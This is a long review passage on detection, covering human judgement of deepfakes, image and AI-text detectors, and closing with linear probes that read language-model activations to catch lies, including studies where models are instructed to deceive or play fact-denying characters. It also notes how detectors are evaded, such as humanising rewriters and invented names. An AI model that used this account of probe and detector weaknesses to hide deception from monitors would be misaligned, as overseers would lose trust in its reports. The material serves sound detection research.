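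One experiment shows a shift in people's criterion with no loss of sensitivity. Groh and colleagues took 16 real speeches and made a second version of each with a voice actor. They then asked 206 people whether they were hearing the politician or an actor, with or without the authentic picture. The last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to the published rates:

| Format | Actor's voice called an actor | Real voice called an actor | d′ | c |
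|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 84.8% | 24.4% | 1.7 | −0.17 |
| Audio with authentic video | 74.9% | 15.6% | 1.7 | 0.17 |

Genuine footage made people more likely to accept the accompanying voice, real or fake, but did not change how well they could tell the two apart. Overall accuracy was about 80 percent in both formats, so that figure alone does not show the effect.

People also behave differently when nobody asks them about fakes. In the last experiment, 200 participants said what came to mind. They voiced suspicion about 32.4 percent of the deepfake videos with sound and 6 percent of the real ones. This gives a d′ of 1.1 and a criterion of 1.0, which indicates strong reluctance to voice suspicion. For transcripts, the figures were 7.3 and 4.8 percent. Seeing an obvious deepfake at the start raised suspicion of fabricated items by 7.4 percentage points and of real ones by 6.3, so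 it mostly made people more suspicious of everything.

The studies disagree on how well people detect deepfakes overall. The 829 participants struggled with a single forged speech, while Groh and colleagues' participants got up to 86 percent right. Groh's participants knew in the first experiment that half the speeches were fake, and received feedback after every answer. Differences in the fakes, politicians and instructions could explain the gap, and no single accuracy figure will describe viewers in general.

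### Believability and memory

In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024), participants watched about 50 short clips of Joe Biden, each labelled "actual video" or "deepfake", and later had to remember which statement had which label. They remembered 93.8 percent of the "deepfake" labels and 84.2 percent of the "actual video" labels. People who found a set of fake statements more believable were worse at remembering which statements were labelled fake and which real (r = −0.37, 204 participants). Because the task tested memory for labels, this correlation doesn't show that they were worse at detecting deepfakes.

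The 27 fake statements ranged from plausible ones, such as a call for Americans to wear masks until at least 2023, to implausible ones, such as a proposal to rename the White House something more politically correct. The correlation doesn't show that the more plausible statements fooled more people, because it compares people rather than statements, using each person's average rating over all the fake statements. False memories could also have raised the believability ratings. Participants gave those ratings after the memory test, so anyone who wrongly remembered a statement as genuine had a good reason to call it believable.

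Tenhundfeld and colleagues show how much plausibility depends on who is judging. Republicans found the fake Biden statements more believable on average than Democrats or Independents did. The mask statement, for instance, averaged 3.4 among Republicans and 2.8 among Democrats. When the analysis controlled for believability, participants who liked Biden less remembered the deepfake labels better. Disliking a speaker therefore seems to make damaging fabrications easier to believe, and may also make people watch more carefully.

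Asking people which cues they use is more direct, but it has its own problems. In Chen and Goh (2026), *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, 195 young adults each judged four videos of public figures and ticked the cues they had relied on. They recognised 72 percent of the deepfakes and 79 percent of the real videos (d′ = 1.4), and were equally confident about both.

Chen and Goh also publish an accuracy figure for each cue, including 0.61 for prior knowledge on deepfakes and 0.70 for intuition. Each figure is actually the share of judgments in which participants ticked the cue, not an accuracy. It equals the number of ticks divided by 390, the number of judgments of that kind of video (237/390 is 0.61 and 274/390 is 0.70). Participants therefore said they used their knowledge of the person or event in about 61 percent of judgments of deepfakes and 62 percent of judgments of real videos.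 Whether this made them more accurate remains unknown, and a checklist may also remind people of reasons they did not have at the time.

### Subject matter in the training of image detectors

A detector can learn from its training images to associate an image's subject with whether it is real or generated. This happens easily because the photographs usually come from existing collections, while the generated images depend on what people typed into a generator. If the photographs show kitchens and buses and the generated images show castles and astronauts, a network can reduce its training error by learning to recognize castles. The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes this failure as a detector collapsing into an object classifier.

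Detectors perform differently on different subjects. *Semi-Truths* (2024) tested six detectors on real and AI-altered images from several collections. One of them, DE-FAKE, was trained on general scenes and did worst on two collections of pictures of people. This may be a leak, where the detector treats faces as a sign that an image is real, or that it is fake. But the detector may instead have never learned what a generator's traces look like on skin. Telling these explanations apart requires both the false alarm rate and the detection rate for each subject.

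The usual remedy is to match the content of the real and generated images before training. Ricker and colleagues describe one team that started with generated images and used reverse image search to find similar real ones. Most others start with photographs and generate a counterpart for each. The crudest method matches only the category, so a photograph of a dog half hidden behind a sofa may be paired with a generated dog in the middle of the frame. Generating the image from a caption of the photograph gives a closer match, and starting the generator from the photograph gives the closest. Captions are also used to build paired test sets.

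B-Free, the detector that reacted least to JPEG compression in Ricker and colleagues' tests, uses this closest kind of matching. According to *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), it was trained on 51,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 309,000 fakes, each generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 from a real image. Further changes to the content, which the paper calls content augmentation, made the detector's scores better calibrated. Its accuracy was above 90 percent even on generators absent from the training data.

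It is unclear how much of the 90 percent comes from matching the content, because the method also used augmentation and a large pretrained network. Isolating the effect of matching would require training the same network twice on equal numbers of images, once with matched subjects and once without, and comparing the two on a crossed test set. Ricker and colleagues did this for compression with their small detectors, and the same design would work for subject matter. Until someone runs that comparison, the case for matching rests mainly on the strong argument that learning the scenes cannot reduce the training error if both classes contain the same scenes.

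Matching has a limit that follows from the same logic. Everyday photographs and their generated twins are nearly all plausible, so training on them neither rewards nor punishes a detector for how it treats a deer in a pharmacy. Its verdict on such a scene is an accident of how the network generalises. Training on pairs with strange subjects would fix this, but strange photographs are scarce. The survey recommends drawing on several photographic collections for broader coverage, and adding generated images found on social media to the test data. Those found images are more realistic, but they have no matched photographs, so they bring back the difference in subject matter that the matching removed. (Adversarial training, which penalises a network for retaining information about the subject, tackles the same problem without new images.)

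Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that many detectors respond mainly to a faint trace that the generator's image encoder leaves across the whole picture. Xu and colleagues earlier found that the difference between photographs and artwork moved one simple detector's score much more than subject matter did. Together, these findings suggest that reliance on superficial processing traces is a bigger problem for trained image detectors than plausibility is. The evidence is indirect, since neither result comes from a test set with rated plausibility.

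### Language models that look for mistakes in the scene

Plausibility matters much more when the detector is a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. When asked whether a picture is real, such a model tends to judge by what the picture shows. *Seeing Before Reasoning* (2025) attributes this to the part of the model that processes images, which learned mainly to recognise their content and is therefore insensitive to subtle traces of forgery. *Can GPT tell us why these images are synthesized?* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes these models as interpreting images more by their meaning than by their signal, much as a person would.

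*Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated Images* (Tan, Ming and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnomReason, a collection of about 21,500 realistic-looking generated images with notes on what makes no sense in each one. The notes come from a pipeline based on GPT-4o, which lists the objects in an image, checks them for impossible features, checks how they relate to one another, and merges the results. One note describes two large pipes resting on a man's shoulder without being held and without denting his jacket. Human annotators accepted or rejected each note, which reduced the average from about 8 per image to 5.9.

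Tan and colleagues also mixed such images with real ones from LAION, a large collection of web images, and asked models which were generated. GPT-4o got 87.8 percent right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.7 percent, and GPT-5 75.2 percent. But *ThinkFake* (2025), which also tested GPT-4o among other general-purpose models, concluded that they fail to distinguish real images from generated ones. The two studies used different prompts and images, so several explanations are possible. One is that the models search for absurdities, and so do well when the average fake contains about six and badly when most fakes contain none. AnomReason would then test the two easy cells, plausible real images and implausible fakes.

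Annotators rejected about a quarter of the anomalies that the pipeline had found, even though every image was generated. A system that finds that many imaginary mistakes in fakes will presumably find some in photographs too, which could cause false alarms. A model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-4o scored 0.39 out of 1 when its explanations had to match the notes that annotators had accepted, on a measure that penalizes both missed and invented anomalies. Wrong verdicts counted as zero.

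In *AIGI-Holmes*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) combine reasoning about an image's content with an examination of its pixels. They trained a multimodal model on 65,000 images with written explanations, including many images chosen or generated because they break physical laws or common sense. In one example, the model labels a picture of a lit candle in a sealed jar as fake because the flame would run out of oxygen. But a candle keeps burning for a while after the jar is sealed, and anyone could photograph it in that time. The explanation therefore shows that the scene is unusual, but not that the image is fake.

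Zhou and colleagues also measured what each part of the system contributes. Its visual components are an image encoder trained to distinguish real pictures from generated ones and a small network that analyses how neighbouring pixels relate to each other.

| Version of the system | General benchmark | Ten newer generators |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on explanations | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| With trained visual components | 86.8% | 97.2% |
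| With the visual components' own scores added to the verdict | 90.8% | 98.9% |
| With further training on preferred explanations | 93.2% | 99.2% |

On the newer generators, training the visual components alone removed more than two thirds of the errors. The written reasoning may make a verdict easier to check, but the system's accuracy depends heavily on something other than common sense. (The image encoder can respond to subject matter as well as to traces, so the gain doesn't all have to come from better use of traces.)

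Content is still worth using in these systems because it seems to help them withstand compression. Under strong JPEG compression, Zhou and colleagues' detector still scored 98.7 percent, while a detector based only on neighbouring pixels fell from 84.0 to 51.6 percent. They suggest that attention to meaning is part of the reason. Compression erases a faint pixel pattern but leaves a sixth finger visible. Content is therefore useful for catching careless fakes that have passed through several messaging apps, though it gives no protection against a forger who checks the picture before sending it.

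The wording of the prompt also affects the verdict. He and colleagues found that longer prompts made a model more likely to call an image fake. Detailed prompts could also lower accuracy, perhaps because they focus the model on the cues they mention. Their solution is to ask for a yes or no first and request an explanation only if the model calls the image fake. Adding two worked examples raised accuracy by about 12 percent. Testers comparing models, or plausible with implausible images, therefore need to keep the prompt fixed, since the effect of a change in wording can be mistaken for a difference between detectors.

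### Plausible fakes and strange photographs

Portraits are a good test of plausible fakes because a face against a plain background is unlikely to contain anything absurd. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), six multimodal models judged facial images from seven generators. Images from Gemini 3 were the hardest to detect. The models caught them 50.4 percent of the time on average, which the study describes as bordering on random chance.

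Catching half the fakes amounts to guessing only if the models also flag half the real photographs. If they flagged 5 percent, their d′ would be 1.65, higher than the insurer's detector's d′ on plausible scenes. A high detection rate can also mislead, because it can come with false alarms on most real photographs, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8 on portraits. Whatever its false alarm rate, a detector that misses half the images from a popular generator will miss a lot of fraud.

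*SynCred-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can detect fabricated images that look credible. The tester gives a model only the image and a fixed instruction, and the model returns a verdict, its confidence and its reasons. The benchmark keeps each image's prompt, category and style as labels hidden from the model, so testers can compare detection rates between, for example, two styles of presentation. These comparisons measure how often models miss plausible fakes. To learn whether plausibility causes the misses, testers would also need implausible fakes from the same generators.

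Much less is known about strange but authentic photographs. The real images in AnomReason's detection test and in AIGI-Holmes come from LAION and COCO, so their accuracy figures mostly measure performance on ordinary pictures. The models will probably do worse on strange ones, because a model that has learned to explain why a scene is impossible can produce such an explanation for a real scene that only looks impossible. The candle in the jar shows how persuasive that explanation can sound. Testing the models on staged pairs like the insurer's doorway, with a customer in one version and a deer in the other, would show whether they raise more false alarms on odd scenes.

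A language model that can't search the web may rate a genuine photograph as implausible because it shows an event from after the model's training ended. If a mayor resigns in October, a model trained that spring may rate a real photograph of the successor in office as implausible, and a user may mistake that for evidence that the file is fake. A tester can check for this by including authentic images of surprising events from before and after the end of training, with cameras and file formats held equal. If the model flags the later images more often, it is judging whether the events are plausible.

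### Wording in speech detectors

People are not very good at recognising synthetic voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73 percent of fakes, and a later one with commercial voice clones in which they were right about 60 percent of the time. In a study of college students, judgments of real and fake varied when the material had political connotations.

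*What You Read Isn't What You Hear* (2025) found that small changes in the wording of synthetic speech can also change the verdicts of software, including both open-source and commercial detectors, even though most speech detectors analyse only sound, not a transcript.

This is a content effect, but probably not a plausibility leak. The changes preserved the meaning, so they should have had little effect on how believable the speech was. But they changed the sounds that the synthesiser had to produce, and therefore the traces it left. For example, Sun and colleagues say that speech synthesisers tend to pronounce common words consistently but may slip into irregular accents on rare or unfamiliar ones. A detector that picks up these slips would respond to vocabulary, but it would still be correctly detecting signs of synthesis.

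The same mechanism could make plausible fakes harder to catch even if the detector has learned nothing about what callers usually say. A forged voice message asking a colleague to approve the usual invoice consists of common words, which the synthesiser handles well. An outlandish message may contain rarer words and therefore more synthesis errors, so the detector would miss the ordinary message more often. Recordings of real people reading both kinds of message can show whether the detector also reacts to content, because they contain no synthesis errors. If it flags the outlandish recordings more often than ordinary ones by the same person, with the same microphone and sounds as similar as possible, then it is reacting to what the speaker says.

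## Detectors of AI-written text

A recording contains sensor noise or synthesis errors that can reveal its origin, but a text consists only of words, so a detector of AI-written text has to find traces of origin in the same wording that carries the content. One large family of detectors measures only how well a language model can predict that wording.

### Perplexity and curvature

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, which may be part of a word). Perplexity summarises the probabilities of the n words that the writer actually used:

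$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Bigr).$$

If a language model assigns four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their perplexity is 2.8, the same as if each word had been one of 2.8 equally likely options. If the last probability falls to 1/400, the perplexity rises to 8.9. Chatbots write by picking likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity, and the simplest detectors flag any text whose perplexity is below a threshold.

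Some subjects are more predictable than others, whoever is writing. DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023, therefore compares a text with altered copies of itself. A second model replaces some of the words, and the score is the drop in log-probability from the original x to the average of its k copies:

$$d(x)=\ln p(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p(\tilde{x}_j).$$

Machine-generated text already consists of likely words, so almost any change makes it less probable. The drop is usually smaller for text written by a person. The score estimates how sharply probability falls when the text is changed slightly, hence the name "curvature".

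Fast-DetectGPT, from the same year, skips the altered copies. At each position it takes the model's whole list of possible next words and works out the average log-probability μ of a word drawn at random from that list, and its variance σ². The score compares the actual words with these averages:

$$d(x)=\frac{\sum_i\bigl(\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\mu_i\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}}.$$

Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, describe it as 340 times faster than DetectGPT and at least as accurate. It also partly corrects for content. For example, nearly every writer continues "the van reversed into the loading" with "bay", but the average μ is also high at that position, so the word adds little to the score.

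### Human writing that looks predictable

These scores count expected wording as a sign of a machine, so they wrongly flag plausible human texts and miss implausible machine texts. These errors fall in the opposite cells of the two-by-two table from the imaginary detector's errors.

The second kind of error can occur when someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The detector receives the answer without the request, so the words look unlikely. Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues called this the capybara problem when they introduced the detector Binoculars in 2024. Binoculars divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how unlikely one language model's predictions for the same passage are according to another. This adjusts the score for unusual subjects.

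In a long text, an odd subject probably affects perplexity less than style does. Suppose a 300-word report has a perplexity of 20, and a change of subject makes five of its words a thousand times less likely. The perplexity rises only to 22.4. After a report first mentions a deer in a pharmacy, further mentions of the deer are not very surprising. Style affects every word, so text written in common words or the stock phrases of official prose can have a low perplexity throughout, even if a person wrote it.

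Famous texts are the extreme case. A language model is trained on so many copies of the preamble to the US Constitution that it can predict nearly every word, so the perplexity is close to 1. Fast-DetectGPT's correction doesn't fully solve this. If the model assigns a probability of 99 percent to each word of a 400-word passage and the other 1 percent to a single alternative, the passage scores 2, which is two standard deviations above the average for random draws from the model's predictions.

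How often ordinary people's writing is wrongly flagged depends a lot on the detector. In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil (2026) ran public detectors on 5,000 persuasive essays by secondary-school students. Three versions of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 15 to 21 percent of the essays, while Binoculars flagged almost none. But Binoculars flagged 10 percent of a collection of short stories and caught only half of the machine-written texts in the main test sets.

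### Current results for likelihood scores

*DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that runs 36 text detectors through one interface, provides the broadest recent results. The table gives AUROCs for telling BBC news texts from ChatGPT's versions. Average log-probability ranks texts exactly as perplexity does. ImBD and ReMoDetect also use scores from language models, but their developers trained those models to pick up machine style or the qualities that chatbots learn to produce.

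| What ChatGPT did | Log-probability | Fast-DetectGPT | ImBD | ReMoDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the text outright | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expanded a human text | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Polished a human text | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Rewrote a human text | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Fast-DetectGPT is nearly perfect in the first row, but in the last row it usually ranks the human original as more machine-like than the rewrite. This may be because professional news text already uses the most natural wording, so a model rewording it must choose something less expected. If so, the score still measures predictability correctly, but predictability no longer indicates whether a human or a model wrote the text.

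Subject matter and generator also affect the results. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC for text that ChatGPT wrote outright falls from 0.99 on news to 0.78 on biomedical text, and it is 0.69 on biomedical text by GPT-4. On RAID, a benchmark with 11 generators and 12 kinds of attempt to evade detection, Fast-DetectGPT scores 0.79 and Binoculars 0.74. RADAR, a trained classifier, scores 0.83, the highest of the 12 detectors that Ebrahimi and colleagues ran on RAID. Most of the machine text in these tests comes from 2023 and 2024 models, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

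The same RAID results show how much the choice of measure matters. One detector had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing, but scored 0.95 on another common measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. That measure rises with the share of machine texts in the test set, and nearly all of RAID is machine text.

### Trained classifiers on local news

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so the direction of any leak depends on what those examples had in common. Morloher and colleagues tested such a classifier on an unfamiliar kind of text.

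They fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on human and ChatGPT answers to questions, along with paraphrases, summaries and translations. They trained a second RoBERTa on a broader collection that included Reddit posts, web text and the output of four older generators. The test set had 1,199 human news articles and 3,597 articles that Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma wrote from the same headlines. They told these three models to write in the plain style of a neighbourhood reporter and not to use typical AI words such as "delve". Each article ended with the first complete sentence after 150 words.

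| Detector and training data | Test texts | AI texts caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, questions and answers | Local news | 46% | 0.08% | 0.896 |
| RoBERTa, questions and answers | Local news | 99.7% | 43% | 0.806 |
| RoBERTa, broader collection | Local news | 48% | 0.08% | 0.995 |
| RoBERTa, broader collection | Wikipedia introductions | 87% | 17% | 0.908 |

A false alarm rate of 0.08 percent is one article out of 1,199. The detector in the third row missed half of the machine articles because the default threshold of 0.5 was too high for this material. Its AUROC shows that it ranks almost all machine articles above almost all human ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.995 means a d′ of 3.6, and a threshold that flagged 1 percent of human articles would catch about 90 percent of the machine ones.

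The 0.995 may overstate how well the detector works. The human and AI articles in each pair shared a headline but had different purposes, because the human articles were national news from HuffPost, while the prompt asked the models for neighbourhood news. Morloher and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. The words that pushed the detector most strongly towards "AI" included "If", "interested" and "questions", as in an invitation to get in touch if you are interested. A person writing for a neighbourhood app might naturally include such an invitation too.

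### Do specific names make a text look human?

Morloher and colleagues also propose that machine-written text escapes detection when it includes specific, invented people and places, an effect they call specificity bias. Their main example is a machine-written report of a trial, which the detectors rated as almost certainly written by a person. An attribution map shows that "Mesa County Courthouse", "Thomas Biggs" and "Judge Rosemary Barkett" pushed the verdict towards "human", and that "Harding", the name of a fictional tourist, had the strongest effect.

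If this is right, it is a content effect that favours the forger, since adding a few names to a prompt costs nothing. But a few attribution maps are weak evidence, because such maps can highlight features that a model does not use. The articles that Morloher and colleagues reprint also fit the claim poorly:

- **Missed, with invented details:** an article about a neighbourhood's Oscar winners, which credits two made-up local residents with real films.
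- **Missed, without them:** an article about a possible Trump campaign, which cites only "local political analysts".
- **Caught despite details:** an article about the stabbing of the rapper Drakeo the Ruler, which gives his birth name, the festival, the stadium and the time.
- **Human but flagged:** Wikipedia entries that give the number of unidentified dead in an Arkansas cemetery and the score of a 1946 basketball game.

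In another flagged Wikipedia entry, the name "John" pushed the verdict towards "AI". Human texts are also not generally more specific than machine texts. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) measured specificity as the proportion of nouns and numerals, and found a higher average for machine text in all three collections it examined. This measure is much cruder than a count of invented people, so the result doesn't refute the claim, but it makes treating specific text as human a poor general rule for a detector to learn.

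The threshold alone explains most of the misses, but names could still affect which articles fall just below it. To find out, researchers could replace each name in both the machine and human articles with a description such as "a judge" or "a tourist" and count the verdicts that change. As a control, they could replace the names with other names.

### Why did it flag Wikipedia?

The detector flagged one of 1,199 human-written news articles, but at the same threshold it flagged 339 of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia introductions. The detection rates in the two tests are hard to compare because the machine texts in the Wikipedia test came from an older generator, GPT-3 Curie. The difference in generator cannot explain the false alarms, which depend only on the human texts.

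Signal detection measures calculated from these rates suggest that the detector was worse at distinguishing human from machine text on Wikipedia than on news, with d′ falling from about 3.1 to 2.1. It was also much more likely to label any text machine-written, with the criterion falling from 1.6 to −0.1. Lowering the threshold to catch more machine-written news would produce more false positives on Wikipedia unless the operator used a separate threshold for each genre.

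Morloher and colleagues call this the Wikipedia paradox and attribute it to the low "burstiness" of formal prose, meaning that its rhythm and predictability vary little. They acknowledge that they did not measure burstiness or perplexity. Averages published by Pudasaini and colleagues offer some indirect support, since sentence length varies less in machine text than in human text in all three of their collections. But a trained classifier doesn't have to use predictability. Much of the human writing in its training data came from Reddit and the web, so it may instead have learned that people write informally.

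Training data can have effects this large. Stowe and Patil trained the same RoBERTa model on 10,000 texts from each of four collections, then tested it on short stories, student essays and social-media profiles, all written by people. Its average accuracy on these texts was 74 percent after training on one collection and 17 percent after training on another. Pudasaini and colleagues trained four simpler classifiers on linguistic features such as word variety and sentence length. The classifiers' F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) were 95 to 97 on the benchmark used for training and 67 to 77 on a second one. A detector's high score on the benchmark it was trained on is therefore very little reason to trust it on text from other sources.

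### Non-native writers and other groups

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English exam. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of these essays as AI-written, but very few essays by American eighth-graders. This was probably because the detectors flag text with low perplexity, meaning predictable wording, and people who know fewer English words tend to use common ones.

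Li and Wan's later, much larger study is harder to interpret. They took 5,138 short essays by 2,569 writers, mostly Asian learners of English, on banning smoking in restaurants and on part-time jobs for students. Twelve language models then wrote an essay to match each one, imitating a writer of the same gender, field of study, level of English and language environment (whether English was a native, second or foreign language). Li and Wan set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5 percent of human text, and used an analysis of variance to separate the effects of the four attributes.

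The analysis calculates a detector's accuracy for every combination of attributes and fits a regression that gives larger groups more weight. It then removes one attribute at a time and measures how much worse the fit becomes:

$$F=\frac{(\mathrm{RSS}_{\text{reduced}}-\mathrm{RSS}_{\text{full}})/\Delta p}{\mathrm{RSS}_{\text{full}}/(n-p_{\text{full}})}.$$

RSS is the weighted sum of squared errors, n the number of groups, p the number of parameters in the regression and Δp the number of parameters removed. A large F means that the attribute explains variation in accuracy that the other three do not. Level of English had a significant effect for all ten detectors, language environment for nine, field of study for five and gender for none.

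The adjusted accuracies show how much language level affected detection. GLTR is an early detector based on how high each word ranks among a model's predictions. The RoBERTa classifier is a detector that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 output.

| Level of English | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | GLTR | RoBERTa (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 (elementary) | 94.8% | 89.6% | 83.7% | 64.9% |
| B1, lower | 94.4% | 88.9% | 83.1% | 64.0% |
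| B1, upper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 82.1% | 58.8% |
| B2 (upper intermediate) | 95.1% | 91.4% | 79.7% | 56.2% |
| Native speaker | 89.8% | 87.5% | 71.8% | 54.8% |

All four detectors are least accurate for native speakers. This does not reverse the 2023 finding, because twelve of every thirteen texts behind each accuracy figure are machine imitations. The figures therefore mostly measure how easily the detectors catch a language model imitating a learner or a native speaker, and a serious bias against real learners could be present without changing them much. If a detector flagged 30 percent of one group's real essays instead of 5 percent, its accuracy for that group would fall by less than two points.

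The analysis also included only 73 native speakers, who form a single category under both level and language environment, so it cannot separate the effects of the two attributes for them. Students are most concerned with whether detectors falsely flag some groups more often than others, and answering that would require someone to publish each group's false alarm rate on the 5,138 human essays.

### The Chicago comparison

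Commercial detectors can do far better than most of those described so far. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages in six genres, all from before 2020. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart of similar content and length to each passage. They compared three commercial detectors with an open RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output. Each cell below gives the detector's false alarm rate, followed by its highest miss rate across the four generators.

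| Genre | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | Pangram | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 1.6% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 31% / 51% |
| Restaurant reviews | 1.0% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% | 0.8% / 2.0% | 52% / 33% |
| Blogs | 0.5% / 4.5% | 0% / 2.1% | 0% / 1.0% | 65% / 29% |
| News | 1.0% / 1.7% | 0.3% / 1.0% | 0.1% / 0.3% | 78% / 14% |
| Novels | 0.5% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.6% | 0% / 0% | 53% / 22% |
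| Résumés | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 69% / 13% |

The commercial detectors make very few errors on formal writing such as news and résumés. Most of their errors are on reviews, which are short. RoBERTa is the one that flags formal writing. Its AUROC on news is between 0.40 and 0.47, which means it rates human-written articles as more likely to be AI-written slightly more often than the reverse. False alarms on formal prose are therefore a fault of particular detectors, and a detector that judges text by its wording can avoid them.

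These rates are somewhat optimistic, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the test passages themselves. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, and no ordinary user could have known that. With one threshold of 0.5 for everything, the results were:

| Detector | False alarms | Misses, depending on the generator |
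|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

A detector that raises no false alarms in 1,992 human-written passages could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.15 percent, or 150 wrongly flagged essays in 100,000. When Jabarian and Imas ran the AI-written texts through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites them to sound human, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram's miss rate stayed low.

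Jabarian and Imas compared finished products, so their results can't isolate the effect of training on the better detectors' performance. Pangram's developers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, described their training method in a 2024 technical report. For each human text, they have a language model write a "synthetic mirror" on the same topic and of similar length, and train the classifier on both, so that it can't use topic as a clue. They then run the classifier over a large store of human writing, collect the texts it wrongly flags as AI-written, generate mirrors of those too, and train it again. This second round concentrates on human texts that resemble AI writing, which are the ones perplexity-based detectors misclassify. Emi and Spero also reported no bias against non-native writers, though they were testing their own company's product.

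The first step resembles the content matching used for image detectors and has the same limit, because nearly all the texts are believable. So neither the training nor the Chicago test shows how Pangram would treat a sincere letter from a man who says he has walked to the Moon. A crossed test set would show this if each person, writing without AI, and each chatbot produced one ordinary account and one very strange one.

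## Lie-detection probes inside language models

A detector of AI-written text can examine only the finished words. If the author is a language model that the investigator can run, a probe can also read the activations the model computed while writing. Lie-detection probes use these activations to judge whether the model believes what it has stated. Plausibility can mislead these probes too, because language models tend to assign higher probabilities to true answers than to false ones, so a probe may detect probability instead of belief.

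### Training a linear probe

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a vector h of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by a set of weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

To train a lie-detection probe, a researcher collects answers labelled true or false, runs the model over them, and saves the activations at one layer. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the labels. These weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores a new answer by how far its activations lie along that direction. Scoring adds almost no computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

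Probes differ mainly in their training examples. Some learn from plain statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa". Others learn from instruction pairs, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes. The researcher puts the same fact in the model's turn twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell which instruction came before the fact. The researcher withholds the last five tokens of the statement from the probe, so it can't simply check whether the statement is true. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, instead have a model answer questions about cities honestly or falsely, then ask it whether it lied. Their Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no".

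A probe's performance depends heavily on its training examples. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on one model and found that the wording of the instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance. On a set of questions where the model knew the answer but was under pressure to lie, the usual wording gave an AUROC of 0.374, while the best alternative, about dishonesty under pressure, gave 0.697. Probes trained directly on each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, so the activations contain the information, but a probe trained on other data may not detect it.

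In a probe's training examples, truth rarely varies independently of other properties. Developers train chat models to be truthful and to follow instructions, so a model's true answers are usually also its likely answers and the ones that follow its instructions. Some training sets strengthen this overlap. In an instruction pair, for example, a true fact placed after an order to be deceptive is labelled "deceptive", and stating it also disobeys the order. The probe can then learn to detect disobedience.

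### Fifteen characters who deny facts

Von Klinski and colleagues tested what probes had learned by having three models play characters who deny facts. Of the 15 characters, five come from the real world (such as a flat-earther and an astrologer), five from fiction (including a citizen of Star Trek's Federation) and five from history (including a medieval physician). The system prompt describes the character but doesn't dictate its answers. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once in character and once as the ordinary assistant, for 8,916 responses in total. A language model filtered the answers, and one of the researchers then checked them by hand.

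A false answer given in character counts as a lie here if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says. This definition is broad, because people wouldn't usually say that an actor playing a flat-earther is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues defend it on safety grounds, because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it.

In this form of the dataset, every false answer follows a character's system prompt and every true answer follows the assistant's, so a probe could separate them from the prompts alone. Shared-persona prefill removes this flaw by putting both answers after the same character prompt. For example, the flat-earther says that the Earth is flat in one version and round in the other. The true answer is now out of character and usually less likely.

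They also built the three reversed test sets, which each set truth against one other property:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees 16 rounds of a quiz that awards points for false answers, most of them answered falsely. A false answer to the next question is then almost certain.
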